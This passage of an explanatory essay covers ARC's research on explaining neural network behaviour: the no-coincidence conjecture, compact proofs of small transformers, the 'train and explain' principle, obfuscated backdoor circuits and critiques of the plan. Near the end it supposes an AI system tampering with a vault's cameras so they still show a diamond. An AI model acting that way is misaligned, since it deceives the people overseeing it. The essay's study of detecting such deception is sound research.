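Random ReLU networks do not suit the conjecture because they do not behave enough like random functions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) identify which activation functions make random networks suitable. They scale the weights so that signals stay the same size from layer to layer, and track the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs.

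In a very wide ReLU network, a correlation of 0.5 between two inputs rises to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and keeps rising towards 1, so a deep network of this kind treats almost all inputs alike. Subtracting 1/√(2π) (about 0.399) from each ReLU makes its average output on standard Gaussian inputs zero. The same correlation then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually to nearly zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that a nonlinear activation makes the outputs nearly independent exactly when this average is zero. For most activations, the width has to grow exponentially with the depth.

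With such an activation, they suggest replacing property P with the property that no input from a given set produces an all-negative output. Earlier sections discussed this kind of verification property, but here the verifier only has to recognise structure that could cause the property to hold. Dunbar and Aaronson take no side on whether the conjecture is true. They argue that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

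### Whether understanding shortens real proofs

The conjecture allows for advice that occasionally misleads a verifier. A stricter test is whether understanding a trained network makes it possible to write a shorter proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest number in a short list. They then compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy, measuring how much computation each proof took and how tight its bound was.

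Suppose the list contains four numbers from 0 to 63. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof relies on attention producing a weighted average, with more weight on larger numbers. It can group lists by their largest number, their last number and the other number that most interferes with the correct output, then check only the worst case in each group. There are about 64³ groups, or 262,000.

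Still shorter proofs replaced the network's tables of weights with simple approximations, such as "larger numbers get more attention", and bounded the remaining error. They generally gave weaker bounds, but at a given length, proofs based on a more faithful account of the network gave tighter bounds. Understanding the network therefore shortened proofs, and the tightness of a proof's bound can be used to measure that understanding.

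The main obstacle was the leftover error, which has no structure a proof could exploit. If 1,000 leftover terms each have size 0.01 and random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3. A proof without a description of the signs has to allow for a total of 10. When the network multiplies several such tables together, the worst cases compound and the bound can become useless. A heuristic argument could start from the presumption that the signs are independent and give an estimate near 0.3.

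Later work extended the method to networks with ReLU layers. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every pair of rearrangements, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations left out something important. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed a ReLU layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Its neurons jointly approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle.

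These results are encouraging evidence that short explanations exist, but they cover only tiny networks on tasks with a known correct answer. People also found the explanations by studying the networks after training, which does not scale to a model with a trillion parameters.

### Searching alongside training

Christiano proposed in 2022 that a computer should search for the explanation during training. His argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that an explanation is no larger than the model. If developers found models by trying random weights, finding an explanation by trying random ones of the same length would take no longer.

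The argument also applies to each training step. Suppose a step tries 1,000 random changes to the weights and keeps the best. Specifying which change was kept takes about 10 bits. If updating the explanation also takes at most 10 bits, trying about 1,000 random changes to the explanation should usually be enough to find the update.

However, an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. Christiano's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit into about 200 bits, but the reason for some regularity might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. The case of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, suggests that such explanations can still be found. Gliders can cause a noticeable regularity only if they often arise by chance in the simulated grid, so a search that examines as many random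 cells as the simulation does should find them too. In this case, the computation needed to run the model limits the computation needed to explain it, even though the size of the model does not limit the size of the explanation.

Gradient descent is harder to analyse. It changes every weight at once in a direction computed from the gradient, so there is no count of failed attempts for the explainer to match. Christiano thought in 2022 that the argument could probably be extended to gradient descent, but said he had neither a strong argument nor a convincing counterexample for the worst case.

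### The "train and explain" principle

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center built this idea into a second version of the matching sampling principle. The original version only states that a good explanation exists. The new one has three algorithms:

- The training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed fixes the initial weights and the random choices of training data.
- The explaining algorithm E reads the same seed and produces an explanation E(s). It may take at most a constant multiple of the time that T takes.
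- The estimator G has to meet the same conditions as before, except that its error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

The conjecture is that every training process T has a suitable explainer E. If explaining takes as long as training, a $100 million training run would cost $200 million with its explanation. ARC calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe. The formal statement would also allow an explainer that takes ten or a hundred times as long as training, because it only requires the ratio to be bounded by some constant.

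Under the principle, every training algorithm has an explainer, possibly a different one for each, but the principle gives no way to write one, so part of the search problem remains. This is still progress, because developers would need one explainer per training algorithm instead of a new insight for every network.

G does not have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose T generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network will typically be almost 5 standard deviations above the mean, with nothing in its structure to show why. E can watch the selection and record that this network had the highest average output of the million, but G cannot confirm this without repeating the selection. ARC also considered a version in which G could do without such unsupported claims, but G's running time would be multiplied by the number of parameters,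 making it a billion times as long for a network with a billion parameters.

This limits who can rely on the explanation. A regulator can check a proof of safety without trusting the developer, but to rely on an explanation of this kind, the regulator must trust the record of training and the program that read it.

### How watching training could defeat obfuscation

The strongest reason for watching training comes from cryptography. In the circuit construction that defeats every fast defender, the defender sees the obfuscated program but not the attacker's original key. A defender with the key could compute the correct output for any input and compare it with the circuit's output. A mismatch would show, after a single evaluation, that the input is the trigger.

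In his 2026 account of ARC's research, Michael Winer argues that extracting everything a finished model has learned is probably infeasible in the worst case, but that it may be feasible to record each new piece of structure as training adds it. Suppose a model learns that a chemical would make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the explanation incorporates the same fact at the same time, the estimator can account for the damage when the model proposes using the chemical. Winer agrees that this could very loosely be described as training a second model that is honest by construction.

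If the attacker's key-puncturing program is itself obfuscated, someone could watch its entire run without seeing the key, and would need a record of how the program was made. Ordinary training is unlikely to hide anything this way, but no theorem guarantees that its intermediate steps are informative. A complete log of a large training run would consist of trillions of tiny weight changes, and nobody knows how to extract the relevant structure from it.

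ARC's method also faces a practical problem, because companies often build new models by further training old ones. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a developer wanted to use the method on a base model from 2024 that was trained without an explainer. He believes ARC's position is that this could make the plan fail, and that the developer might have to train a new model from scratch.

### What an explainer might miss or waste time on

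Training can find a method that works without finding out why it works. A network could learn the Fermat test from labelled primes and composites, because weights that implement the test make few errors. Training would not need to use Fermat's little theorem. If an explainer needed the theorem to account for the network's accuracy, it would have to solve a harder problem than training did in a similar amount of time.

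Matolcsi also raises the opposite worry, that the explainer might explain too much. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned any theory that connects the two. A quality measure that rewards deeper explanations could lead the explainer to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, and it might use up its budget before it reached anything relevant to deception. He calls this the problem of capacity allocation.

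Some facts should be left unexplained. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the full reason involves decades of American politics that are not in the weights. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and considers them the most likely point of failure in ARC's plan. If an explanation can include "Obama follows Barack" without a further reason, it might also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" in the same way, which would make it useless for detecting deception.

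An ARC researcher replied to these points in 2026, reporting that ARC's view had changed and that it now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, including facts it would once have accepted without explanation. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins against a given opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. A single explanation, about as large as the model, should help answer typical questions about it, and the estimator should work out unimportant details when it runs. The explainer then need not decide which behaviours deserve attention.

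An explanation still needs brute facts for data from the outside world, but the researcher proposes to prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts should search for something more basic. The criterion is reasonable, but ARC has not tested it. The researcher concedes that the new view makes the agenda look much more ambitious, since the explanation now has to cover all of the model's learned structure.

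Explanations that appeal to goals create another difficulty. We can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of putting it there, without knowing how they do it. Similarly, saying only that a competent AI system wants the vault's cameras to show a diamond would explain the footage equally well whether the system protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras. But ARC can't ban such explanations, because a system may rely on people or other AI systems whose inner workings it does not know. Matolcsi never learned which of these explanations ARC would allow. The 2026 reply partly agrees, accepting that if an AI system builds another one, ARC's method does not guarantee that the second is aligned.

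Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues at ARC usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10% to 20% chance of success, but he puts it at about zero.

The closest thing to a worked example is a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains only the second. Low-order cumulants are not enough to explain this network, so ARC proposes using a set of tables that describe the network's function as a polynomial. ARC believes an explainer could learn these tables in parallel with gradient descent. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to compute the network's average output from the tables.

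Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. His best guess is that explanations should be compressed descriptions. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, but computing the weights from them requires repeating the whole training run. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC's 2025 account leaves open whether an explainer could find such descriptions as quickly as training finds the weights. Winer says that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".
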